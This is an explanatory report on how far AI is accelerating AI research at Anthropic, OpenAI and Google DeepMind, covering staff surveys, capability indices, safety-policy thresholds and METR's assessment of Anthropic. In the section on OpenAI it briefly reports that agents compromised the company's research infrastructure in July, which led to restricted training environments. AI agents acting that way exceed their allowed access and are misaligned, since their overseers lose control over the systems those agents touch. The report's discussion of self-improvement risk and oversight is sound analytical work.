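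A different commenter suggested that Greenblatt or the AI Futures Project draft the survey they wanted, in case the labs did not know what to ask. The commenter was hopeful because Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, had named better data on internal acceleration as one of his priorities for the year.

A reader raised the opposite challenge, suspecting that Greenblatt would reject a claimed uplift of 4x whatever the evidence. In his post, however, Greenblatt named the kind of survey he would trust and said how much his forecasts would move. He also thought that people at Anthropic should push their own forecasts later if the uplift turned out to be well below what they believed.

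### Todd's estimate

Benjamin Todd used Greenblatt's figure that spring to test whether AI had caused the jump in Anthropic's capability index. Mythos Preview appeared to represent about six months of progress in two, so AI would have had to roughly triple the pace of progress to explain the whole jump. Todd assumed that AI made labour 1.6 times as productive and derived an overall speedup of about 1.2 times. Greenblatt had given the 1.6 for engineering only, but the error hardly affects the result because his figure for all research labour was 1.55.

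A speedup of 1.2 is far below 3. Anthropic also built Mythos Preview largely with the help of earlier, weaker models, which makes AI an even less likely explanation. Todd thought the gain was only just becoming noticeable. He added that if the staff were right about their figure of 4, a runaway feedback loop could be much closer than he believed.

Todd also made a rough argument for a modest figure that doesn't depend on Greenblatt. On METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14-hour tasks half the time, but it reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about an hour, and these tasks are tidier than most research. Todd judged that a model like this could automate less than half of a researcher's work. If so, the researcher's productivity would less than double, unless she could switch to projects that use huge amounts of basic engineering.

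The AI Futures Project told Todd that it had a similar estimate, so three sets of forecasters agreed on a number near 1.6. Their agreement largely reflects Greenblatt's judgement, because Todd had taken the number from Greenblatt and Kokotajlo later relied partly on Greenblatt too.

### After METR's assessment

In November METR concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people found METR's result surprising, and argued that anyone who had to change their mind a lot must have made a mistake earlier.

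The two results overlap only at the edge, since METR would not have been surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. METR's doubling also includes causes other than AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated an overall speedup of 1.7 from AI alone. Greenblatt's private estimate from the summer was also 1.7, but for researcher uplift. By his conversion, that uplift makes AI progress only 1.23 times as fast, and an overall speedup of 1.7 would take a researcher uplift of about 3.7, close to the 4 that he had thought very unlikely in April.

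The true figure may be higher still. Cotra, whom Greenblatt helped with the modelling, suggested that researcher uplift at Anthropic might be around 10. Cotra assumed a larger software speedup than Greenblatt did and accounted for efficiency gains getting harder to find, which Greenblatt's conversion leaves out.

Greenblatt's estimate for April could still have been right. Cotra's summary of METR's findings allows for several causes when the pace first picked up, with AI becoming the main one later. In one of their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assumed an AI-driven speedup of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. By Greenblatt's conversion, researcher uplift would have risen from 1.6 to 3.7 over that period, with the gain doubling about every three months. In August, Kokotajlo had settled on a doubling time of five months, partly out of respect for Greenblatt's view that growth was slower.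 On this reading, Greenblatt was roughly right about how much AI was helping in the spring but badly underestimated how fast that help was growing.

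## Anthropic's staff surveys and official statements

Anthropic publishes two kinds of estimate of its own speedup. Staff estimate in surveys how much more they get done with AI, and the company estimates in system cards, risk reports and interviews how much faster its AI is improving overall. The staff estimates rose from about 1.5x in August 2025 to about 12x in autumn 2026, while the company's estimates of overall progress stayed below 2x. Both could be right, because progress depends on more than staff output.

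### What staff report

Anthropic gave most of the earlier results as percentage gains. A gain of 100% is an uplift of 2 in the table.

| Date | Model | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 132 engineers and researchers | Productivity gain from using Claude | about 1.5 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 technical staff, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | Productivity gain, after testing the model on their own research tasks | median 2, mean 3.2 |
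| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 technical staff, with less focus on heavy users | Productivity gain from using the model | median 2, mean 2.5 |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 members of research teams | Output compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway | median and geometric mean both about 4 |
| Autumn 2026 | Unreleased internal models | unknown | Uplift, in informal reports | about 12 |

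The August 2025 survey was part of a wider study, which also included 53 interviews, of how AI was changing work at the company. Staff used Claude in 60% of their work and felt 50% more productive, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. A similar survey a year earlier found 28% and 20%, according to *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025). Respondents also said that 27% of the work would not have happened without Claude, so part of the gain was extra work rather than the same work done faster. Anthropic noted that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were the best models available when it collected the data.

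A month later, with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller group of heavy users gave the median of 1.25 that the AI Futures Project used as the start of its trend. The two groups probably had different ideas of what counts as a productivity gain, since a better model is unlikely to have helped heavier users less. Neither figure is therefore a reliable baseline for the other.

Anthropic gathered each estimate more carefully for Claude Opus 4.5. It recruited 18 technical staff, mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code. They spent over two hours trying the model on their own AI research tasks, took notes, and then estimated how much it raised their productivity. The mean estimate was 3.2 times their productivity without the model. Nine reported at least a doubling, and they must have averaged more than 4.4 times, because the other nine all reported less than 2. Even among heavy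 users, the gain depended heavily on the person or the kind of work.

Most of the 18 respondents said they would rather lose access to Opus 4.5 than to Claude Code. Anthropic concluded that Claude Code contributed more to the gain than the model did. If the reported gain rises between two surveys, the newer model may therefore not be the only cause.

Anthropic also formally used this survey to help decide whether the model was dangerously good at AI research. It could rule that out only if fewer than half of the respondents believed the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job and the median productivity estimate was below 3. Opus 4.5 passed easily, since none of the 18 respondents thought it could do the whole job. Four months later, the median for Mythos Preview was 4, which would have failed the second condition. Anthropic had warned that the survey and its thresholds would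 probably change, and by then it was relying on other arguments.

The survey for Claude Opus 4.6 had 16 respondents, whose estimates ranged from 1.3 to 8. The median stayed at 2 and the mean fell to 2.5, although the model was better. Anthropic explained that its previous surveys had focused on "superusers". It said that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use the model can't judge it well. With so few answers, one person can also move the mean a lot. If a single respondent gave the 8, leaving that answer out would lower the mean from 2.5 to about 2.15.

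Five of the same 16 people thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, either already or after three months of work on the tools around it. Some of the five had also given answers that seemed to contradict this, such as very low estimates of their own uplift. Anthropic contacted all five, and each had either used an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. This is a reason for caution about the survey's other answers. METR reviewed a risk report that relied on the survey. It thought the survey provided little evidence about risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

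### The fourfold figure

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reported that its staff's uplift had a geometric mean of about 4x compared with no AI assistance. A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, so a few very large answers raise it less than they raise an ordinary mean. For example, answers of 2, 4 and 30 have an ordinary mean of 12 but a geometric mean of about 6.

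The card did not say how many people were behind the figure of 4, which came from a different survey than the one it described of 18 people. That survey asked about the model's strengths and weaknesses. One of the 18 thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not talk through the answers with respondents this time, but it suspected that doing so would lower these numbers, as it had with Opus 4.6.

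Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the figure of 130 respondents and a median of around 4, and refers readers to the Opus 4.7 system card for the method. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the card's extended survey was about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.7. The median of 4 and the geometric mean of 4 therefore probably describe the same poll. If so, the answers were spread fairly evenly around 4, with roughly as many people answering 2 as 8.

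Anthropic partly answered Greenblatt's question about whether it believed the number. It expected the true uplift in March to be "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's subtleties and because METR has shown that developers can overestimate their gains. It still found the overall claim plausible. It thought a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times as fast as they could without AI, which it considered consistent with an eightfold rise in the amount of code its engineers merged. Even with the discount, the speedup Anthropic described is well above Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55.

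The timing of the poll may have inflated the answers, because staff had been using Mythos Preview for five weeks at most. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic made several claims that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. The company followed up and found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. If staff overrated the model's best work, they may well have overrated its everyday help too.

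Uplift probably rose a lot with Mythos Preview, but the rise from 2 to 4 in a month isn't a reliable measure of how much, because the two surveys differed. The March poll had eight times as many respondents as the Opus 4.6 survey, and the wider sample should have lowered the result, judging by the fall in the mean between the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 surveys. Its question was also more specific. It asked only about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should have lowered the answers by excluding tools and clean-up jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. But it also asked for a comparison with no AI at all, which could have raised the answers if some earlier respondents had been comparing the new model with the previous one.

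The figure of 12 has even less evidence behind it. Cotra reported in November 2026 that Anthropic staff were informally claiming an uplift of about 12 from internal models. Nobody has published a question, a sample or a spread of answers. Cotra mentioned the claim because it was close to Cotra's own estimate of about 10, based on the company's overall pace. That estimate gives the figure some support, but Cotra called it very uncertain. If 4 and 12 measure the same thing, the gain above 1 grew from 3 to 11 between March and early November, doubling about every four months. That is between the 3.5 months that the AI Futures Project calculated from earlier surveys and the 5 months that Kokotajlo chose. However, the staff most likely to talk about their uplift may be those who have gained the most, and an informal figure does not correct for that.

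### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's statements about its overall pace mostly address whether it has crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the AI capabilities it would consider dangerous and what it would do about them. One of the dangers is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic worries that this could threaten international security or quickly upset the balance of power, and it wants the threshold to apply early, before progress becomes extremely fast.

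The version of the policy in force when Anthropic released the Mythos Preview card had two alternative tests. A model would meet the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would meet the second if, for reasons related to the automation of AI research, it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace, which Anthropic summarised as roughly two years of progress in one.

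A new version took effect in July 2026. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold for dramatic acceleration under two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The faster pace is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

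The first condition's baseline is fairly demanding, since a company cannot meet it just by recovering from a slow year. But expected progress now counts as well as observed progress, so Anthropic can no longer set aside the newest model's contribution, as it did in April in the argument that Greenblatt called backward.

The word "plausibly" also matters because the cause of faster progress is hard to prove, and a policy that required proof might never apply. Under the July wording, Anthropic would need good reason to think that something other than AI caused the speedup.

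The threshold is a ratio of the actual pace of progress to the old pace, with a condition about the cause, so Anthropic could be below it even if AI had more than doubled its rate of progress. Suppose efficiency gains have become harder to find, and progress without AI would have slowed to 0.8 times its old rate. If AI makes progress 2.2 times as fast as it would otherwise be, the actual pace is only 1.76 times the old one, which is below the threshold.

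In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic called the danger from automated research "not applicable", mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic could no longer cite the missing capability as a reason to call the risk low, and would have to rely on its safeguards. It already does this for the danger that a misaligned model with access to sensitive systems might cause harm. Anthropic accepted that this danger applied to Mythos Preview and published a separate assessment that took its safeguards into account. Earlier versions of the policy also tied automated AI research to security. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic mentioned a requirement for protection strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

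A forecaster can treat 1.8 and 2.1 as the same estimate, but the difference matters to Anthropic because its threshold is 2. The company measures the speedup itself, using data that outsiders mostly can't see. It has a commercial interest in staying below 2, but also some reason not to understate its progress to customers and investors.

### What the company says about its overall pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an early estimate in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel at the start of 2026. He put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months before. Greenblatt's April estimate was almost the same. Around the time of the interview, Anthropic staff were reporting a median uplift of 2x from Opus 4.6. By Greenblatt's conversion, a true researcher uplift of 2x would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, so Amodei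 was probably discounting the staff's figure as well as converting it. He did not publish a calculation to support his estimate.

In the Mythos Preview card in April, Anthropic plotted its best models' AECI scores against time and fitted two straight lines, one to the earlier models and one to the later ones. The ratio of the slopes is a pace ratio. It ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across the three dates Anthropic tried for the change from one line to the other, so the choice of date alone could put the company on either side of 2. There were few models to fit, the score for Mythos Preview had large error bars, and a different set of benchmarks could have changed the result.

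Anthropic still concluded that it was below the threshold, because it did not think AI had caused the faster pace. It had interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that the models of the time had not helped significantly. The company called this its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate publicly, since the advances were secret.

Anthropic separately estimated that the staff's uplift should speed up overall progress by a factor of less than 2. Kwa quotes a stronger statement from the company, that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI and was concentrated in carrying out engineering rather than research judgement. Neither statement gives a lower limit. Amodei's figure of 1.15 would fit both, and 1.7 might too.

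The next few system cards reported less striking results. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on Anthropic's long-run trend, which he took as a sign that Mythos Preview had been above it because of its size. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model as on the expected trendline and well below the company's engineers at AI research. It repeated the comparison with its staff in the card for the 5.1 versions and still rated the risk from automated research as low.

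Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers February to July, kept the company's rating of "low" for automated research. The blog rud.is observed in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic held this rating with noticeably less conviction, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. SiliconANGLE quotes the report's threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic did not think it had reached this threshold, but wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before.

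Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises Anthropic as saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The quoted threshold instead compares the pace of research with an earlier period. Anthropic was below 2x on both measures in August, so the difference did not yet matter. It could matter as the figures approach 2x, because either measure could reach that point first.

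Outsiders would have had trouble checking the August assessment using public models. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos.

By the autumn, Anthropic was publishing estimates in its system cards. Mowshowitz reports a figure of about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model, the smallest type of Claude, and a speedup of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. The two probably measure different things. Mowshowitz says the 1.7 rises when internal models are added to the index, which makes it a ratio of the new pace of progress to the old one. The 1.5 looks more like the part of the speedup that Anthropic was willing to attribute to AI. If so, the two figures are compatible, and AI accounts for most of the faster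 pace but perhaps not all of it.

If the 1.5 figure is comparable with Amodei's figures, the overall gain from AI grew from about 5% in mid-2025 to between 15 and 20% in early 2026 and at least 50% by September. They may not be comparable, because they come from an interview and a system card that may define the gain differently.

Anthropic went further in the filing for its share offering, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra reported in early November. Companies use such filings to warn about anything that could hurt the business, so Anthropic committed itself to very little by writing "may". But it would have had no reason to write "imminently" if it still believed, as it said in April, that it was well short of a doubling. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold, based on METR's assessment of the company that same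 week.

The filing is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April estimate that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of roughly 40. If overall progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, that estimate implies a speedup of about 1.3 at an uplift of 4 and 1.6 at an uplift of 12. The 1.6 figure agrees well with the Opus 5.5 card. But staff uplift would still have to rise from 12 to 40 before progress doubled, which would take about seven months if uplift kept doubling every four months. By Greenblatt's conversion, however, a true uplift of 12 would already make progress almost three times as fast. Anthropic has probably either dropped its April estimate or come to expect much faster growth in uplift than its staff have reported so far.

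## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI has published more detailed data than Anthropic on how its researchers use AI, but it does not appear to have stated a speedup figure. Google DeepMind concluded in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its research overall, although its chief gave AI much more credit in an interview the following month.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

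OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers everyone in the company's research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. It reports that many staff have the impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but gives no speedup figure.

By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent runtime for each eight-hour human day. A researcher can run several agents at once, and some of those start more agents. The ratio measures runtime regardless of what the agents achieve, so six hours spent on a wrong approach count as much as six hours spent fixing a serious bug.

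If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much research labour as its staff alone provide. Because this is like adding staff rather than making existing staff faster, the work would go about twice as fast under the square-root rule that the AI Futures Project uses for engineers. By Greenblatt's conversion, overall progress would then be only about 1.3 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because agents finish some tasks many times faster than people do, or lower because agents do a lot of work that nobody would have paid a researcher to do.

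Spending on agents also rose steeply. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day in November. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed that most of the median researcher's increase came after late July, and guessed that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers don't pay for this computing themselves, so they have little reason to stop when an extra agent is worth less than it costs.

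The growth in use depends heavily on the unit. The periods in this table differ, but none is longer than about a year.

| OpenAI's measure | Earlier level | Later level | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code that the median researcher's AI tools generate | November 2025 | June 2026 | more than 50 times |
| Median researcher's daily use, at customer prices | about $50 in April 2026 | more than $600 in mid-August | about 12 times |
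| Code per researcher | earlier average | November 2026 report | about 7.45 times |
| Agent runtime per workday of human labour | less than 1 workday before June 2026 | 3.1 workdays in mid-August | more than 3 times |

The first row comes from research that OpenAI announced in *How agents are transforming work* (2026). It also found that the median employee in a legal role was generating 13 times as much as before, but that doesn't mean they work 13 times as fast. Code output is closer to what researchers need, but it also exaggerates the gain. Epoch AI, which studied the code of OpenAI's agent Codex, treats time savings estimated from code output as an upper bound, because some of the code would not exist without AI.

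The number of experiments is a still closer measure of research progress. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking the figure in January 2025. OpenAI says that this is correlated with the use of Codex, but that its available compute has also grown significantly since 2025. More compute would allow more experiments even if the agents were no help. The count also doesn't measure how large the experiments were or whether anyone learned anything from them.

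OpenAI's research was also disrupted in August. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company restricted the environments it uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. It also paused this training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. From 7 August it restricted the Astra model further, and the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Experiments per person could therefore reach a record even as work on the company's most capable models slowed.

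Some of OpenAI's better evidence comes from how often researchers ask colleagues for technical help. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. This suggests that agents have removed a delay, because a researcher who gets an answer from an agent doesn't have to wait for a colleague. It doesn't show how much of the working week those delays used to take.

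OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress would probably rise less than its measures of activity. As AI takes over some tasks, the tasks it can't do take up more of people's effort, and the supply of compute may matter more. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, it found that every type grew between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. Planning takes fewer words than coding, so its share of output understates its importance. Still, OpenAI says people set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

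### How often the agents succeed

Success on tasks that researchers hand over to AI is more informative than runtime. In September OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of such tasks, grouped by how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

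In the same report OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, with the subtitle "The jagged frontier". According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), its main result was that agents finished without help 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. So although the system can do some tasks that would take a researcher days, agents working without help still fail at more than half of these shorter ones.

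A made-up example shows how much time the rise from 23% to 46% might save. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 23%, the average task takes about 2 hours 40 minutes of the researcher's time, a task time saving of 1.13 times. At 46%, it takes just under two hours, a saving of 1.5 times. The actual gain is probably larger, since a failed attempt often contains something useful and may need only a short correction. But the gain also depends on how easily people can tell success from failure.

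The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Agents would therefore help a researcher who watches training runs for crashes overnight much more than an engineer who makes models run efficiently.

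The success rates have biases in both directions. Researchers have been giving agents longer and higher-level tasks over time, so the agents may have improved more than their success rates suggest. But the September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If many of those were failures that nobody noticed, the true success rate is lower than reported.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. From the best ECI scores in September, Naam estimated that a leading model should succeed 80% of the time at benchmark tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. This was 133 times the task length that OpenAI's internal data supported (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length that Google's did (about 9 minutes).

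These figures are strikingly low, but they are very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. If 15% of requests were impossible as written, perhaps because the researcher left out a file or the idea doesn't work, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Something like this seems to be happening in OpenAI's data. Three-hour tasks are 15 times as long as 12-minute tasks, but success only falls from 80% to about 46%, so much of the failure probably has little to do with length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections readers raised.

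Even if the short horizon estimates are right, they are stronger evidence against AI replacing researchers than against AI speeding them up, because someone who checks an agent every ten minutes can still finish a day's coding in a morning.

### Whether OpenAI's models are improving faster

The most relevant output in OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) is a series of ECI scores for the company's own models, which can be used to calculate a pace ratio. Agent use and task success describe the research process, but finding out whether progress itself is faster requires looking at the models that come out of it.

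On the public version of the index, OpenAI's main acceleration came in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have contributed much. Epoch AI finds that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that this faster rise was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which led the field at the time. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed about the same.

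A steady pace since then doesn't rule out a recent speedup. METR (2026) pointed out in July that capability trends lag, because a gain appears only once a lab has built a model that benefits from it. OpenAI's agent use rose most steeply between June and August 2026, so even the models it released that autumn may have gained little from it.

Another measure does show a sharp change in 2026. OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 of the models it has trained since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI tested base models, which have not yet had the later training that makes them useful assistants, on a fixed set of material from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until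 February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

An AI speedup of 1.2, or even 2, could not by itself make OpenAI's progress seven times as fast, so something else must have contributed, such as a much larger training run or a better base model design. The old trend may also have been unusually slow because OpenAI was focusing on reasoning, which comes from later training and barely shows up in this measure. That would explain why OpenAI's acceleration appears in 2024 on the ECI but in 2026 on loss. The test material is OpenAI's own code, so newer models may also have had an advantage if their training data included more code like it.

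When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said AI progress up to then had been "surprisingly slow" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*). He expected "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". The fall in loss fits that forecast, but he could have been expecting the improvements to come from larger training runs as much as from AI's help.

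### Google DeepMind's October statement

Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, and Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced its safety work the same day in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reports that AI is automating some components of the research, but humans remain involved.

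Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it. It also reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

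The 88% is weak evidence against a large speedup, because it counts a change the same way whether an engineer rewrote half of it or typed one sentence of guidance. If AI cut the time for every change to a quarter, coding uplift would be 4 even if a person took part in all of them. The figure is better evidence that the company cannot yet leave its software to AI, which is needed to judge how close the company is to full automation.

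The steady index is more relevant because it measures results. If the pace of progress had doubled for long enough to affect several models, the index should have shown it. But a speedup of 1.1 or 1.2 times could easily be too small to distinguish from noise, and Google DeepMind's statement doesn't rule that out, because it uses the word "significant". The statement is therefore compatible with Greenblatt's estimate for the leading labs in April, and he had ranked Google DeepMind well behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

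Google DeepMind, like Anthropic with Mythos Preview, attributed an above-trend model to something other than AI's help. But "organisational investment" is hard to separate from AI's help, since a company might reorganise its teams to make better use of agents.

### Kavukcuoglu's remarks

On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and how quickly the company released them. The company released four between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal describes AI systems that help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. This is more modest than what the term usually suggests, which is AI that improves itself with little human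 help. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents already control part of the compute that the company uses to develop the next Gemini models. This could matter more than their share of the code, because an agent that decides which experiments to run is doing some of the work that usually limits the benefit of faster coding. But the agents' share of the compute could be anything from a small trial to a large part of the budget.

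Kavukcuoglu's remarks do not strictly contradict the October report. According to the report, research as a whole had not sped up significantly, while he said that AI was a major factor in recent gains. AI can do much of the work without speeding up research if, for instance, the research has also become harder. Frequent releases also don't necessarily mean fast progress, because one round of research can produce several models of different sizes and costs.

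The two statements conflict in emphasis, and probably over Argon, the first of the four models. In October the company attributed Argon's score to compute and organisation, but seven weeks later its chief executive credited AI's help for the whole series. Agents may have become more useful in between, but that can't have affected a model that was already out. The October statement deserves more weight as an estimate of the speedup up to that point because it draws on an index and records of code changes, whereas a chief executive promoting new models has good reason to make the process sound advanced. His remarks are better evidence of where the company thinks it is heading.

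### Whether the labs really differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each chose to measure different things, which accounts for much of the large apparent difference between them in their reports.

The companies' results look more alike where their measures are similar. OpenAI's code per researcher has grown about 7.45 times, and the code that Anthropic's engineers merge has grown about eightfold, although they may count code differently and use different starting periods. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May, and AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's. In Naam's comparison, agents reach 80% reliability on 12-minute tasks at OpenAI and 9-minute tasks at Google. If Google DeepMind had published its agents' total runtime and OpenAI had published only the share of code changes that need a human, their reports might have given the opposite impression.

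The difference in pace between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is harder to explain away, because both companies rely on an internal capability index. Anthropic's index has clearly started rising faster, while Google DeepMind's rose at a steady pace until Argon. But a pace ratio compares a company with its own past. nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's public scores show a single doubling of pace in late 2025, much like OpenAI's a year earlier, and asks whether both came from large-scale training of reasoning models. On that view, Anthropic's ratio is high now partly because it sped up later than OpenAI. Anthropic would still be improving somewhat faster than OpenAI, since it was also slightly faster before, but the difference would be much smaller than that between a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 1. The public scores are sparse and noisy, so a few new models could change this picture.

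The real difference between the companies is probably smaller than their statements suggest, but not zero. Anthropic staff had Mythos Preview from February, while OpenAI's agent use rose most steeply in late July. The gain from AI may be doubling every four or five months, so a difference of a few months matters. Labs could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty by publishing the same measures for the same months. Naam wants Anthropic to release task data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR notes that calculating AI's share of the speedup from such data would also require estimating how much human researchers and training compute contributed.

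## METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic showed METR far more internal data than it publishes and let METR make its own estimate. On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase.

### How METR worked

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

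Mowshowitz quotes METR's fuller list of what it saw. The list includes metrics from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR worked entirely from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It could therefore question how Anthropic interpreted a benchmark score, but it could not rerun the benchmark. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, although the access it gave was better than METR had expected.

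METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement, but METR had the right to tell readers that information had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to AI companies if it criticised redactions. None of this seems likely to have produced a result of 2, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

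Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that split. The check might also have helped with the acceleration estimate, because a company that moves experiment compute from safety research to capabilities research will improve its models faster without any extra help from AI.

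### The main estimate and its baseline

Most of METR's team thought it likely that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or to 3. The estimate is a ratio of the two rates of improvement, so it includes every cause of the faster progress.

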